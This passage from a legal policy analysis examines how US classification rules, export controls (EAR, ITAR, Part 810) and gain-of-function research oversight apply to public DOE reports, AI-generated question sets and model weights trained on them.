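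A third test comes from the "mosaic effect" in open-data policy, in which a dataset that is harmless alone becomes risky when someone combines it with other available information. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to consider this effect before they release a dataset to the public through the government's data catalog. OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025) requires them to take into account what other agencies have published and what is generally in the public domain. The Congressional Research Service's *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) confirmed that the guidance remained in effect after the change of administration that January. It was still in use in May 2026, when Hannemann's *Implementing OMB M-25-05 in Wildland Fire* explained this duty to people who manage wildfire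 data.

| Test | What makes the combination sensitive | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association, Part 1045 | Two or more facts produce a classified statement | A derivative classifier, using existing guidance | The document is classified |
| Compilation, Part 1045 | Selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value | A derivative classifier if a guide topic applies, otherwise the Director | The whole document is classified |
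| Compilation, Executive Order 13526 | The items together reveal a new relationship | An official with authority to classify, or a classifier using a guide | The compilation is classified |
| Mosaic effect, OMB guidance | Other available information raises the risk | The agency that holds the dataset | The agency may withhold or redact, but doubt favors release |

The mosaic test is the broadest of the four, because an agency has to look beyond the dataset under review. But it is also the weakest, because OMB presumes openness and says that in doubtful cases "openness should prevail." The guidance also discourages limiting how much data each user can take, which is a standard defense against aggregation. Agencies may slow automated requests for security reasons, but they should not use such limits to obstruct harmless scraping or archiving, and gathering a training set would usually count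 as harmless.

It is unclear whether this duty covers DOE's preparation of reports for AI training. A cleaned set of reports could be a "data asset," which DOE would have to list in the catalog even if it didn't release the reports there. But the risk assessment is required only before release through the catalog, so DOE might not have to do one if it gave the set directly to a partner company.

### Why an outside developer cannot finish the test

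A developer with no access to secrets can read Part 1045, sort reports by subject and look for worrying combinations, but it cannot find out whether S is on a list of classified statements, because the lists are in the guides. Agencies must limit the guides to people who need them for their work, even when a guide is unclassified. This is reasonable, since an adversary with a full set of guides would know which statements to look for.

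The Department of Energy (2022) counted 128 classification guides in a review that year. Of these, 88 contained 3,374 topics on national security information under the executive order, not counting Restricted Data topics. DOE said it could not merge the guides into one because need-to-know limits apply between subjects. These limits also affect DOE's own staff. To gain a broad certification at headquarters, a classifier must pass more than 30 tests covering nearly 50 guides, less than half of the total. A collection that spans most of the physical sciences could easily cover more subjects than any one classifier is trained to judge.

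The arithmetic also favors people who have the guides. Suppose a collection has 100,000 reports and each contains one fact that matters. The number of possible pairs is

100,000 × 99,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 5 billion.

A reviewer who checked one pair of facts a second would need about 158 years to check every pair, without considering combinations of three. Someone with the guides could instead start from the few thousand topics and check which of them the collection supports, but a developer without the guides has to start from the facts. Working from the topics would still be a large job, and a reviewer would miss combinations that no guide lists, but a team could attempt it.

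A developer that suspects its collection may contain Restricted Data must protect it at its highest potential level even before anyone reviews it, and an ordinary company has no computers approved for this. Anyone may write to the Director with a question about policy, and the Director aims to answer within 60 days. But a company that looks hard for dangerous combinations may have to stop work while a less careful competitor carries on, which gives companies a reason not to look. DOE could reduce this incentive by reviewing the assembled collection itself, since it has both the guides and the secure computers.

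At DOE, one official, the Director, makes almost all new classification decisions. This works when difficult cases are rare, but it would create a bottleneck if a program flagged thousands of combinations that no guide covers.

### Question sets

The concept of association applies directly to synthetic questions. Suppose a model is given the two reports and writes a question that puts A beside B, with S in the answer key. The question and its answer are in effect a very short document that a classifier could classify, even though both facts were already public. Part 1045 requires a review of any new material that incorporates information from the open literature that may be Restricted Data. If the material is for public release, the Director or a DOE official with delegated authority must do the review.

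The law can therefore cover a question, so the claim that document rules miss the question set is too strong. But there may be no point at which anyone applies the law. Release review normally begins when an author submits a report. If a program writes half a million questions overnight, no author submits them, and the staff running the program may have no reason to suspect that any one of them needs review.

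A question set could also raise a compilation problem. Developers want questions that require reasoning, so they may discard any whose answer appears in a single report. That selection would leave mostly conclusions that nobody had written down. Most would be harmless, such as how long a coat of paint lasts. But if the set covered a sensitive field thoroughly, the Director might find that it had more value than the reports it came from.

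Checking the answers is also difficult, because people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the classification status or technical accuracy of anything in the open literature that is, or may be, Restricted Data. Part 1045 explains that a comment can do more damage than the publication did, by confirming where the information is, that it is classified or that it is correct. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the notice that introduced the current rule, changed "public domain" to "open literature" in this requirement. The new term is more careful, since a fact can be in print and still be classified.

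Under DOE's agreement with Arcee on Genesis-Science-1, DOE scientists are to validate results for Arcee. If a cleared scientist marks S as the right answer to a question built from public reports, that seems to confirm that S is accurate. Someone who only suspected S after reading A and B could learn from the validated answer key that a government expert agreed. Removing the question without comment avoids this, unless outsiders can compare the lists of questions before and after.

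The same question may also have a different legal status depending on who wrote it. Part 1045 counts anyone performing work under an agreement with the federal government as a contractor, so Arcee would probably qualify for its work on Genesis-Science-1. A company with no such agreement could download the same reports and generate the same question. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify that company's version, and only in writing. DOE must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, which need not give any details. It is unclear how this procedure fits with the presumption that new Restricted Data is classified from the start.

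The executive order has no equivalent power. It applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. It would usually not cover a relationship that a private company discovers among public reports.

### Weights

It is much less certain that these rules apply to the weights. The Code of Federal Regulations defines matter to include any representation of information "regardless of physical form or characteristics," which could cover a file of weights. Classified matter is anything that "contains or reveals" classified information. If a model outputs S whenever someone asks about the subject, its weights arguably reveal S.

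A model that reaches S only when the user supplies A and B is a harder case. A good physicist could do the same, and DOE leaves physics textbooks unclassified even though a reader could use them to derive S. A model that learned A and B in training and combines them when asked falls between these two cases. Researchers have shown that models can infer facts that no training document states. Part 1045 does not settle which of these models would be classified, and DOE does not appear to have published a decision on the question.

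If the weights count as matter that may contain Restricted Data, DOE has to review them before their public release. Part 1045 would then already provide a legal basis for a security review of Genesis-Science-1. Neither DOE nor Arcee has described such a review. It would be difficult, because classifiers normally compare a document with a guide. Here they would have to question the model, and failing to get S out of it would not prove that nobody else could. They also could not delete a passage from the model as they can from a document, so DOE would have to approve the weights, withhold them or have the model retrained.

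Timing also matters because, under the executive order, an agency can reclassify information it has declassified and properly released only if it can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention. Published model weights would fail that condition within hours. Part 1045 sets no such condition for Restricted Data, but reclassifying a model that thousands of people had downloaded would protect very little.

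### What the government has said about AI

In Notice 2026-01, issued on March 30, ISOO (2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information or controlled unclassified information (CUI) into AI systems connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to environments without the necessary security approval. It also advises agencies to involve their security, technology and CUI staff in deciding what a system may handle.

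The notice calls an AI system "open" if it may learn from what users type and "closed" if it stays the same until its developers change it. An open-weight model that a laboratory ran on its own machines without updates would be closed in this sense. The distinction helps prevent leaks by users, but it does not address what a model learned before the laboratory obtained it.

ISOO tells agencies to follow all of Executive Order 13526, which includes the clause on compilations. But its notice does not discuss compilation, training on public data or the release of weights. The closest it comes is a remark that AI systems can "manage and manipulate organizational information at scale in new and novel ways." An agency could follow every instruction in the notice and still publish a model trained on a sensitive combination of public reports.

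DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing 'classification guide' for large language models* reports that an audience member at a February 2024 conference asked Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, whether language models might consolidate unclassified data and unintentionally reveal classified information. Lugo said he had probably heard the question five times already that day. He could not officially call it a problem yet, but he was fairly confident it could happen because people could already combine unclassified data in this way. Language models concerned him because of their speed and the amount of information available to them.

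Lugo also doubted whether anyone could trust what a model produced. This limits the danger, because a user who gets ten versions of S, nine of them wrong, and cannot tell which is right has learned little. But reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers is meant to make models more reliable, so this protection may weaken in the case at issue here.

Lugo's task force was writing a classification guide for language models and supporting a group working on government-wide guidance. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever finished its guide. The Department of Defense's basic staff training now covers the general principle, with *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security* warning that combining unclassified data may make it classified. This warning may make people more careful with a spreadsheet, but it doesn't include a method for judging a training set.

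### Two historical tests

In 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had worked from unclassified sources. The government argued that some of the article was secret, and that it could restrict even public information if someone combined it into something dangerous. In March Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication after finding that the article contained ideas that were not public. After a newspaper printed a letter with similar information in September, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that fall.

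No appeals court ruled on whether the government can suppress a combination of public facts, so the case is weak authority for either side. In practice, the lawsuit went badly for the government. The injunction delayed one article by about six months, and the publicity encouraged other people to investigate the subject. By suing, the government also signaled that the article was worth reading. DOE's rule against commenting on open literature avoids sending that signal, but it makes it harder to warn a developer about a particular report.

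The Nth Country Experiment tested whether people could make such inferences. In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists who had not seen classified weapons information to design a nuclear weapon using only open sources. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. DOE has therefore had good reason to worry about inference from public literature since long before language models existed.

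The experiment also shows that classification can do little about it. The laboratory could lock up the physicists' design, but the books and papers they had used stayed in libraries. The public's protection came mostly from the time and skill the work required and the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material. A model would not supply the material, but it might reduce the time and skill needed. We can't estimate by how much from this experiment, because it involved only a handful of people who already had doctorates.

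### The risk of unlimited secrecy

Mosaic reasoning can be abused. Almost any fact could reveal something sensitive when combined with others, and an official who refuses to say what it would reveal is very hard to contradict. Applied to AI, the argument could justify closing any scientific collection, since a large enough set of reports will always support conclusions nobody has checked.

Officials already classify and withdraw too much, as the 2006 audit of re-screened records found. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, argues that most classification decisions are subjective and that agencies lack objective standards. She notes that the last government-wide counts are from 2017, when agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. Without a current total, outsiders cannot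 know how often officials classify something because of what it might reveal in combination with other information.

The objection is stronger against some tests than others. Association is the strictest test, because the classifier needs a particular statement that existing guidance covers, and a second classifier with the same guide could check the decision. The executive order's clause is nearly as strict, since the official has to find a new relationship and be able to describe the damage. Compilation under Part 1045 is looser, because "sufficient value" is a matter of degree and a large training set will always be valuable.

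A reviewer who wants to withhold part of a collection should therefore try association first and write down, in a suitably protected record, the statement that the facts would together reveal. If the reviewer cannot identify such a statement and no guide topic covers the compilation, the case for withholding is weak, and the reviewer ought not to withhold the material, under the rule that significant doubt prevents classification. This would let some dangerous combinations through, because reviewers will not think of everything. But if officials could close public science without identifying the conclusion they feared, the record of past withdrawals suggests that they would do so too often.

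## Applying export controls to reports, questions and model weights

Classification can cover a combination of public facts, but export controls mostly stop applying once information is public. Under Executive Order 14363, DOE must hold its outside partners to export-control rules, but these rules usually don't restrict a public report. It is harder to decide how they apply to answers written from the report and model weights trained on it, because those were not public before.

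### The three regimes

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods and "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Part 734* applies the regulations to almost everything in the United States and everything of US origin abroad. This includes software and "technology," roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Most items covered by the regulations need no license. Whether an export needs one depends on the item's entry on the Commerce Control List, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

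Sending technology out of the United States is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign person inside the country, even in conversation. The second case is a deemed export, which BIS treats as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa reads a controlled drawing in Texas, the employer has exported it to Canada.

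The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. The ITAR's US Munitions List has 21 categories of "defense articles," such as firearms and spacecraft. The ITAR also control "defense services," which include some kinds of help to foreign persons, and "technical data," the information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defense article. Releasing technical data to a foreign person counts as an export even within the United States. The ITAR are much stricter than the EAR, since exporting technical data requires a license in advance with few exemptions, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

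DOE runs the third regime under 10 CFR Part 810, which covers Americans' assistance to nuclear work abroad, such as designing reactors or making their fuel. The rule applies to technical data, training, consulting and working knowledge. DOE authorizes much of this in advance for a list of countries and decides other cases individually. Sharing covered technology with a foreign national in the United States can also require authorization. BIS leaves technology that falls exclusively under Part 810 to DOE, so DOE could be both the sponsor and the regulator of a model that contained a lot of information about reactors.

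### What counts as public

All three regimes exclude public information and the results of fundamental research, though on different terms. The EAR's terms are in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* and the section after it. The ITAR's definition of public domain is now in section 120.34 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *22 CFR Part 120*.

| Regime | Public information | Fundamental research |
|---|---|---|
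| EAR | Unclassified technology or software that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination," including in open libraries and on public websites | Research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish, if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions |
| ITAR | Published information that the public can get through bookstores and newsstands, open subscriptions, second-class mail, public libraries, patent offices, open conferences in the United States, or a release that the responsible agency approved | Basic and applied research at accredited US universities, if scientists ordinarily publish the results and neither the university nor the government restricts them |
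| Part 810 | Information and technology that anyone can get without restriction | Results of basic and applied research that scientists ordinarily publish |

Under the EAR, posting on the Internet counts as publishing, so a report on OSTI.GOV is plainly not subject to them. The ITAR's list of ways to publish does not include the Internet, but a report on OSTI.GOV probably still counts as published, because the site is a library in most senses of the word and a government agency approved its contents for release.

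The ITAR's research exclusion covers only universities, so a national laboratory's report has to qualify as published information. But under the EAR, research at a federally funded research center, which includes nearly all of DOE's laboratories, can count as intended for publication even though the laboratory reviews it first. In an older official example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a scientist's DOE grant requires clearance before publication. The EAR do not apply to the paper, but a scientist who skips the clearance may face penalties under other laws.

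Withdrawing a report can also affect whether export controls apply to it. Information is outside the EAR if someone "has" made it available, but outside the ITAR only if it "is" published and generally accessible. Read literally, these rules could bring a withdrawn report on a military subject back under the ITAR, unless libraries still held copies, but leave it outside the EAR. When NASA closed its server in 2013, the question of whether the ITAR applied again would have arisen for a great many reports at once.

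### Stagg v. Department of State

The leading case on combining public information began in 2015. Stagg P.C., a law firm that specializes in export controls, planned to give talks and publish free guides on complying with the ITAR. As examples of technical data, it wanted to reprint, "aggregate and modify" material that was available in bookstores and libraries but that the government had never approved for release. Foreign nationals might attend the talks or read the guides online, so if the material still counted as technical data, the firm would be exporting it without a license.

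Two State Department statements worried the firm. In May 2013, replying to comments on a proposed change to the ITAR, the department wrote that anyone who combined public data for use on a defense article would usually have to draw on proprietary information or would end up with a data set that was no longer public. The department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) then proposed that technical data made public without authorization should not count as public domain. The department described this as an existing requirement that the new text would make explicit, but it never adopted the proposal on public domain.

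The firm sued that October, arguing that requiring a license before speaking violated the First Amendment. In January 2016 Judge Shira Scheindlin refused to suspend the requirement while the case went on. The firm had declined to describe its examples, so she had to assume the worst, such as leaked data on highly sensitive defense systems. An appeals panel upheld her decision in December. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not promise that the firm could safely republish unauthorized material, and argued that moving something from an obscure journal to the Internet increased the danger of foreigners getting it. The same argument could apply with more force to a model trained on every obscure report in a collection.

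In January 2019 another trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, ruled for the government but rejected its reading of its own rules. She found that the definition of public domain did not require authorization and did not exclude material merely because someone had combined or modified it. According to Midpage's *Stagg P.C. v. US Department of State* (2019), a summary of the ruling, controls would still apply if the combined data met the ITAR's definitions on other grounds. She also held that a library could be online but the Internet as a whole was not one, and that posting controlled data on a public website was an export.

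The firm appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ended the case with *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020). The judges agreed with Failla that "bare aggregation" does not take material out of the public domain, since each piece is still published and generally accessible. They also distinguished changes in form from changes in content. A publisher may change the typeface or cut superfluous text, but if someone changes the technical content of data about a defense article, the result is no longer in the public domain, and exporting it requires a license.

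The government argued that aggregation could create new technical data if the person combining the material had the necessary expertise and intended to apply it to a defense article. The Second Circuit did not need to rule on that argument because Stagg wanted only to teach. A broad set of science questions is not meant to be applied to a defense article either, but a set built around one weapons system might be.

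How far the case protects anyone else is uncertain. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and the appeals court vacated Failla's judgment because the ITAR did not cover the firm's plans, which left the firm with no injury to sue over. The government still cannot enforce the license requirement against Stagg for this kind of speech. Trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, which answer to the Second Circuit, will probably adopt its reading because the outcome depended on it. Courts elsewhere, including in California, where Arcee is based, could disagree. The State Department could also change the result by rewording the regulation, since the judges interpreted its text and did not decide the constitutional question.

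### Help based only on public information

Helping a foreign party use public documents may require a license even when the documents themselves do not. The ITAR's definition of a defense service has long covered assistance, including training, in designing, producing or using a defense article, and that part of the definition does not mention technical data. The University of Mississippi tells its researchers that the exclusions apply only to research results, and that training foreign nationals on defense articles is a separate matter. In a 2013 notice, the State Department took the less strict view that using public information would not be a defense service, but it was discussing a definition it had only proposed.

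The EAR similarly separate information from activities. They exclude published information and software, but a different section covers certain activities by Americans anywhere in the world that relate to nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, with no exception for people who work from public sources. Part 810 exempts the transfer of public information but also controls training and consulting, so an engineer who spends a month explaining public papers to a foreign reactor builder should ask DOE first. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns that, because of sanctions, sending even public information to an embargoed country may require a license.

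These rules are easier to apply to a consultant, who knows who the client is and what the client wants, than to a published model. A developer that posts weights for everyone has no particular foreign client, so it would be hard to call each download a defense service. But if a company's engineers adapted a model to help a foreign manufacturer build military aircraft, they would probably be providing a defense service, even if every training document had come from OSTI.GOV.

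### The paint report as four objects

The invented report on how fast a paint wears away in sea air shows where license questions arise.

**The report.** The report needs no export license. The EAR do not apply to it because section 734.7(a) covers both public collections and public websites. The ITAR and Part 810 would not apply even if the report were unpublished, because bridge paint is not a defense article or nuclear technology.

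Storing the paint report in one collection with the footbridge report and a hundred thousand others raises no new question under *Stagg*, and the EAR's definition of "published" has no clause on aggregation. Correcting scanning errors in the reports changes only their form. The difficulty comes from material that was never public, such as simulation outputs and run logs from the laboratories, which does not become "published" by being stored with public reports.

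The EAR treat an unpublished "computer-readable dataset" as published when someone submits it with the intention of making it public. But the recipients have to be co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organizers or researchers doing fundamental research, and a company training a commercial model may be none of these. Sending the data to an American company inside the country is not an export, but if the data includes controlled technology, the company may need a license before its foreign engineers can open the files.

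**The question set.** The answer "five years" is in neither report, so their publication does not cover it. In the language of *Stagg*, someone has changed the content. This hardly matters for paint, because the answer is not sensitive. The ITAR also exclude engineering principles "commonly taught in schools" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). But if the same process produced an answer that matched an entry on the Commerce Control List, the developer would have to determine whether it needed a license, a question that did not arise for either report.

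Whether the EAR apply to the question set depends largely on whether the developer publishes it or intends to. If the developer posts the questions for anyone to copy, section 734.7 excludes them, because posting counts as publishing. If the work is fundamental research and the developer intends to publish it, section 734.8 excludes the set in the meantime. A company that keeps its questions as a trade secret qualifies for neither exclusion, and may need a license for each foreign engineer who reads a controlled answer. Under the ITAR, by contrast, posting new technical data is an export, so publishing it without approval would be a violation.

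Somebody would also have to identify which answers contain controlled information. At one minute per answer, a specialist would need about four working years to check half a million answers against the control lists.

The EAR control both technology and software but no longer specify which category model weights belong to. If the developer posts unclassified weights without restricting further copying, section 734.7 should exclude them from the EAR in either case. A license on the download page that forbids redistribution could prevent the exclusion from applying.

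If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, the question becomes whether the model's answers need an export license. A foreign user who asks about the paint receives a harmless number. But if the model gave that user controlled technology that was not public, the company would arguably have exported it. With open weights, the user can generate the same answer on a computer overseas. No American company transmits that answer, so there may be no exporter who would need a license.

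The ITAR treat software as technical data if it is "directly related" to a defense article. That description would be hard to apply to a general science model but would reasonably fit a model trained to design parts for one missile. Posting such a missile-design model could be an export even if DOE's reviewers had approved every report used to train it.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

For a time, the EAR had an entry for model weights. The Federal Register (2025) published BIS's AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule limited exports of advanced chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. If weights were produced abroad with controlled American technology, the entry also covered versions altered by post-training.

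The rule exempted open weights because BIS judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. Genesis-Science-1 would therefore have been exempt on release, whatever data DOE had trained it on. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful open ones, since a foreign buyer could download an equivalent. Even for closed models, the threshold was based on how much computation the training took, regardless of what the data contained, so a small model trained only on weapons engineering would not have met it.

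In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) and others reported this as a repeal, but the text remained in the regulations. A year later, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking exports of weights against the rule, even though Commerce was not enforcing it.

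BIS also issued guidance that May on using chips to train AI models, listed in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Under this guidance, a company may need a license to supply chips, or computing time on them, if it knows that the customer will train a model for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance applies to customers based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to Americans who knowingly support such training. It addresses the danger more directly than a threshold on computation does, because it is based on the model's purpose. But it also depends on what the supplier knows. A developer that trains a general science model on public reports has no weapons purpose, and after an open release it will not know who is using the model or why.

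BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in a rule it presented as a way to stop foreign companies from getting around chip controls by using data centers in other countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) lists entry 4E091 among the provisions removed. An investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), reports that BIS also removed the definition of "model weights".

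As of December 2026, the Commerce Control List has no entry specifically for model weights. The EAR's general provisions and the restrictions on helping weapons programs can still apply to weights that a company keeps private. The new controls concern hardware. For example, an exporter needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China. None of these controls depends on which documents a model was trained on.

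### Whether the exclusion should cover AI training

One view is that the exclusion protects science and free speech and should apply to AI training as it does to everything else. It lets researchers discuss published work with foreign colleagues without asking a lawyer, and a developer can tell fairly easily whether a report is public. BIS's 2015 proposal, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, called the exclusion a long-standing position that the bureau shared with the State Department. The exclusion also helps the government in court. In *United States v. Mak* (2012), another federal appeals court upheld the ITAR against a free-speech challenge, partly because the regulations don't cover published scholarly work. Controlling public reports in training sets would weaken the government's defense of its other rules. Most of the burden would fall on American developers,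 since foreign ones could keep training on copies they already had.

The opposing view is that officials wrote the exclusion for human readers. The ITAR's list still includes newsstands and second-class mail. Someone who bought a technical journal had to understand it, find the related papers and work out how they fitted together. The effort this took gave some protection, and a model could remove much of that effort. This is a fair criticism of the ITAR's wording, but it is weaker against the EAR, which expressly mention websites and computer-readable datasets.

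Two exceptions in the EAR provide a better argument for treating weights differently. The regulations still control some encryption software after it has been published, as well as files posted online that are ready to load into a machine tool to produce the frame or receiver of a firearm. Both the software and the files perform a task when a user runs them, and model weights resemble the firearm files more than they resemble a report.

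An official can find out what a machine-tool file makes by examining it, but nobody can yet tell from a set of weights everything the model could help with. The 2025 rule relied on computation instead, so it ignored what the model had learned. An exception for dangerous open weights would need a test of what the model can do, and proposals to limit access to models trained on DOE data have the same difficulty. The case for changing the exclusion for reports is much weaker, since the public can already read them and controlling them would burden ordinary research. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule, including its repeal of the entry for weights, until January 19, 2027.

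## Applying oversight of dangerous life-science research

US oversight of dangerous biology starts when a scientist proposes an experiment, earlier than classification and export controls, which deal with information that already exists. Some of the biology reports on OSTI.GOV may therefore have had an additional review, but nobody has to repeat that review when a developer puts the reports into a training set.

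For years this oversight centered on dual use research of concern (DURC). The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines DURC as life-science research that can be "reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. An outcome is reasonably anticipated if experts in the field would give it a non-trivial chance, but not if they would consider it possible but highly unlikely.

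### Review under the 2024 policy

The policy, issued on May 6, 2024, merged three earlier ones and divided the research it covered into two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | All federally listed "select agents and toxins" and most pathogens in the two highest risk groups of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Any pathogen with pandemic potential, or one that the work could reasonably turn into one |
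| Outcomes | Any of nine, including greater transmissibility, virulence or toxicity and resistance to treatment | Any of four, including greater transmissibility or virulence in humans |
| Final test | The research is DURC | The research could reasonably produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), or an eradicated or extinct one, that may pose a significant threat |
| Reviewers | The institution and the funding agency | The same two, plus a panel from the agency's parent department |

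The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, makes the first assessment and tells the funding agency if the work might fall into either category. If the agency is considering funding the proposal after judging its scientific merit, it notifies the institution. A committee of at least five people there decides which category applies, if any. It also weighs the risks against the benefits and drafts a risk-mitigation plan.

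The agency then decides whether the benefits justify the risks and whether to approve the plan. For Category 2, it first gets the department panel's recommendation. Experiments in either category cannot start without approval, and if a project moves into one of them partway through, the investigator has to stop work and go through the same steps. An institution that does not comply can lose federal funding. The policy covers scientists at government-owned, contractor-run laboratories, which include most of DOE's.

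A risk-mitigation plan covers communication as well as laboratory work. Investigators must follow its limits throughout the project, including in talks they give before publishing. If an institution concludes that the only workable measure is not to do the research or not to communicate it, the 2024 policy suggests asking the funding agency for advice. The policy also states, in its guidance to committees, that placing research in a category does not necessarily mean anyone should withhold it.

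These plans make screening harder because a published report may leave out a result to comply with a plan, and need not mention the omission. The institution does not have to publish the plan and must keep it for only three years after the project ends. A model that is good at filling gaps could supply the missing result, and the developer would not know that it had been left out deliberately. For recent biology reports, DOE could ask the institutions, while they still have the records, whether a plan existed.

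### The 2025 order and the policy now in force

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), in which he blamed the Biden administration for allowing "dangerous gain-of-function research" with too little oversight. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy; OSTP took more than 14 months.

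The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, supersedes the 2024 policy and its predecessors and no longer includes DURC as a category. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and that could have "significant negative societal consequences." The outcomes resemble those in the 2024 policy, but the new policy has no list of agents. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on consequences.

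If a project could lead to one of the seven outcomes, an agency may fund it only after a new independent body has reviewed and recommended it. Under the 2024 policy, the institution's committee usually looked at a project only if the investigator flagged it. Now every investigator who applies for federal life-science funding must state in writing whether the proposal meets either definition, and an official at the institution certifies the application. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and a false answer can lead to up to five years of ineligibility for federal life-science funding. This should catch more omissions, although it still relies on investigators to recognize the risk in their own work.

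The new policy keeps risk-mitigation plans, which can require cybersecurity measures, restrictions on transferring technology, advance notice to journals and other limits on sharing information. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the federal health department's preparedness office (ASPR), says the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

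As of December 5, 2026, the new policy has formally replaced the old one, but agencies and institutions still have time to put it into practice. Its deadline for setting up the review body was October 18, and agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to form their committees. The 2025 order suspended federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research, and that suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are in place. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* says such projects remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements. It is unclear whether the review body is operating yet.

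Both policies depend on conditions attached to federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the United States has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the program that regulates select agents. The new policy only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures.

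### Finished reports do not trigger review

Both policies apply to proposed or ongoing projects. Suppose a laboratory wants to repeat, with a small change, an experiment from one of twenty published papers. The investigator has to ask for a review if the work might fall within the policy. A developer who adds all twenty papers to a training set is not planning to handle any organism, so has no project to submit for review.

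Many of the reports will never have had a DURC review. The oldest of the policies that OSTP replaced dates from 2012, and much of OSTI's collection is older than that. Neither the 2024 policy nor the 2026 one calls for institutions to go back and check finished work.

One sentence in the 2026 policy instructs research institutions to "avoid public release of information compromising national security" or the safety and security of life-science research. The policy's definition of a research institution includes companies and government agencies that do such research, so a national laboratory could read the sentence as applying to a new dataset or model. But the sentence doesn't specify who should review a release or what test to apply. It also comes directly after instructions on institutional oversight, so it may mainly concern what institutions disclose about their own reviews.

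### What the policies say about AI

The 2024 policy's guidance on computer-based, or "in silico," research was not binding. Under the heading "Voluntary Guidance," it encouraged institutions to oversee computational work, whoever funded it, that could produce models "directly enabling" someone to design a PEPP or a new agent or toxin. It recommended that institutions weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the work should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share results and datasets responsibly.

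The advice was also narrow. The word "directly" fits a specialized biological design tool better than it fits a language model trained on a hundred thousand reports on subjects as varied as groundwater and paint. The advice mentions only datasets "related to the biological agents or toxins under study," which suggests data that a project produces. It does not cover gathering other people's published work to train a model.

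The 2026 policy replaced this advice with a short passage on what the new rules cover. The rules do not prohibit purely computational research, even if it involves developing models or designing new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern." This covers research in a country that the government lists as a concern, and research abroad by a listed institution or person. The policy does apply if someone proposes to make something designed on a computer and the result would meet the policy's definitions. OSTP is also to convene an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous projects.

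This exception would probably not apply to an open-weight model just because someone in a listed country downloads it, since no US agency is funding that person's research. The exception matters more when the government pays for a project with foreign partners.

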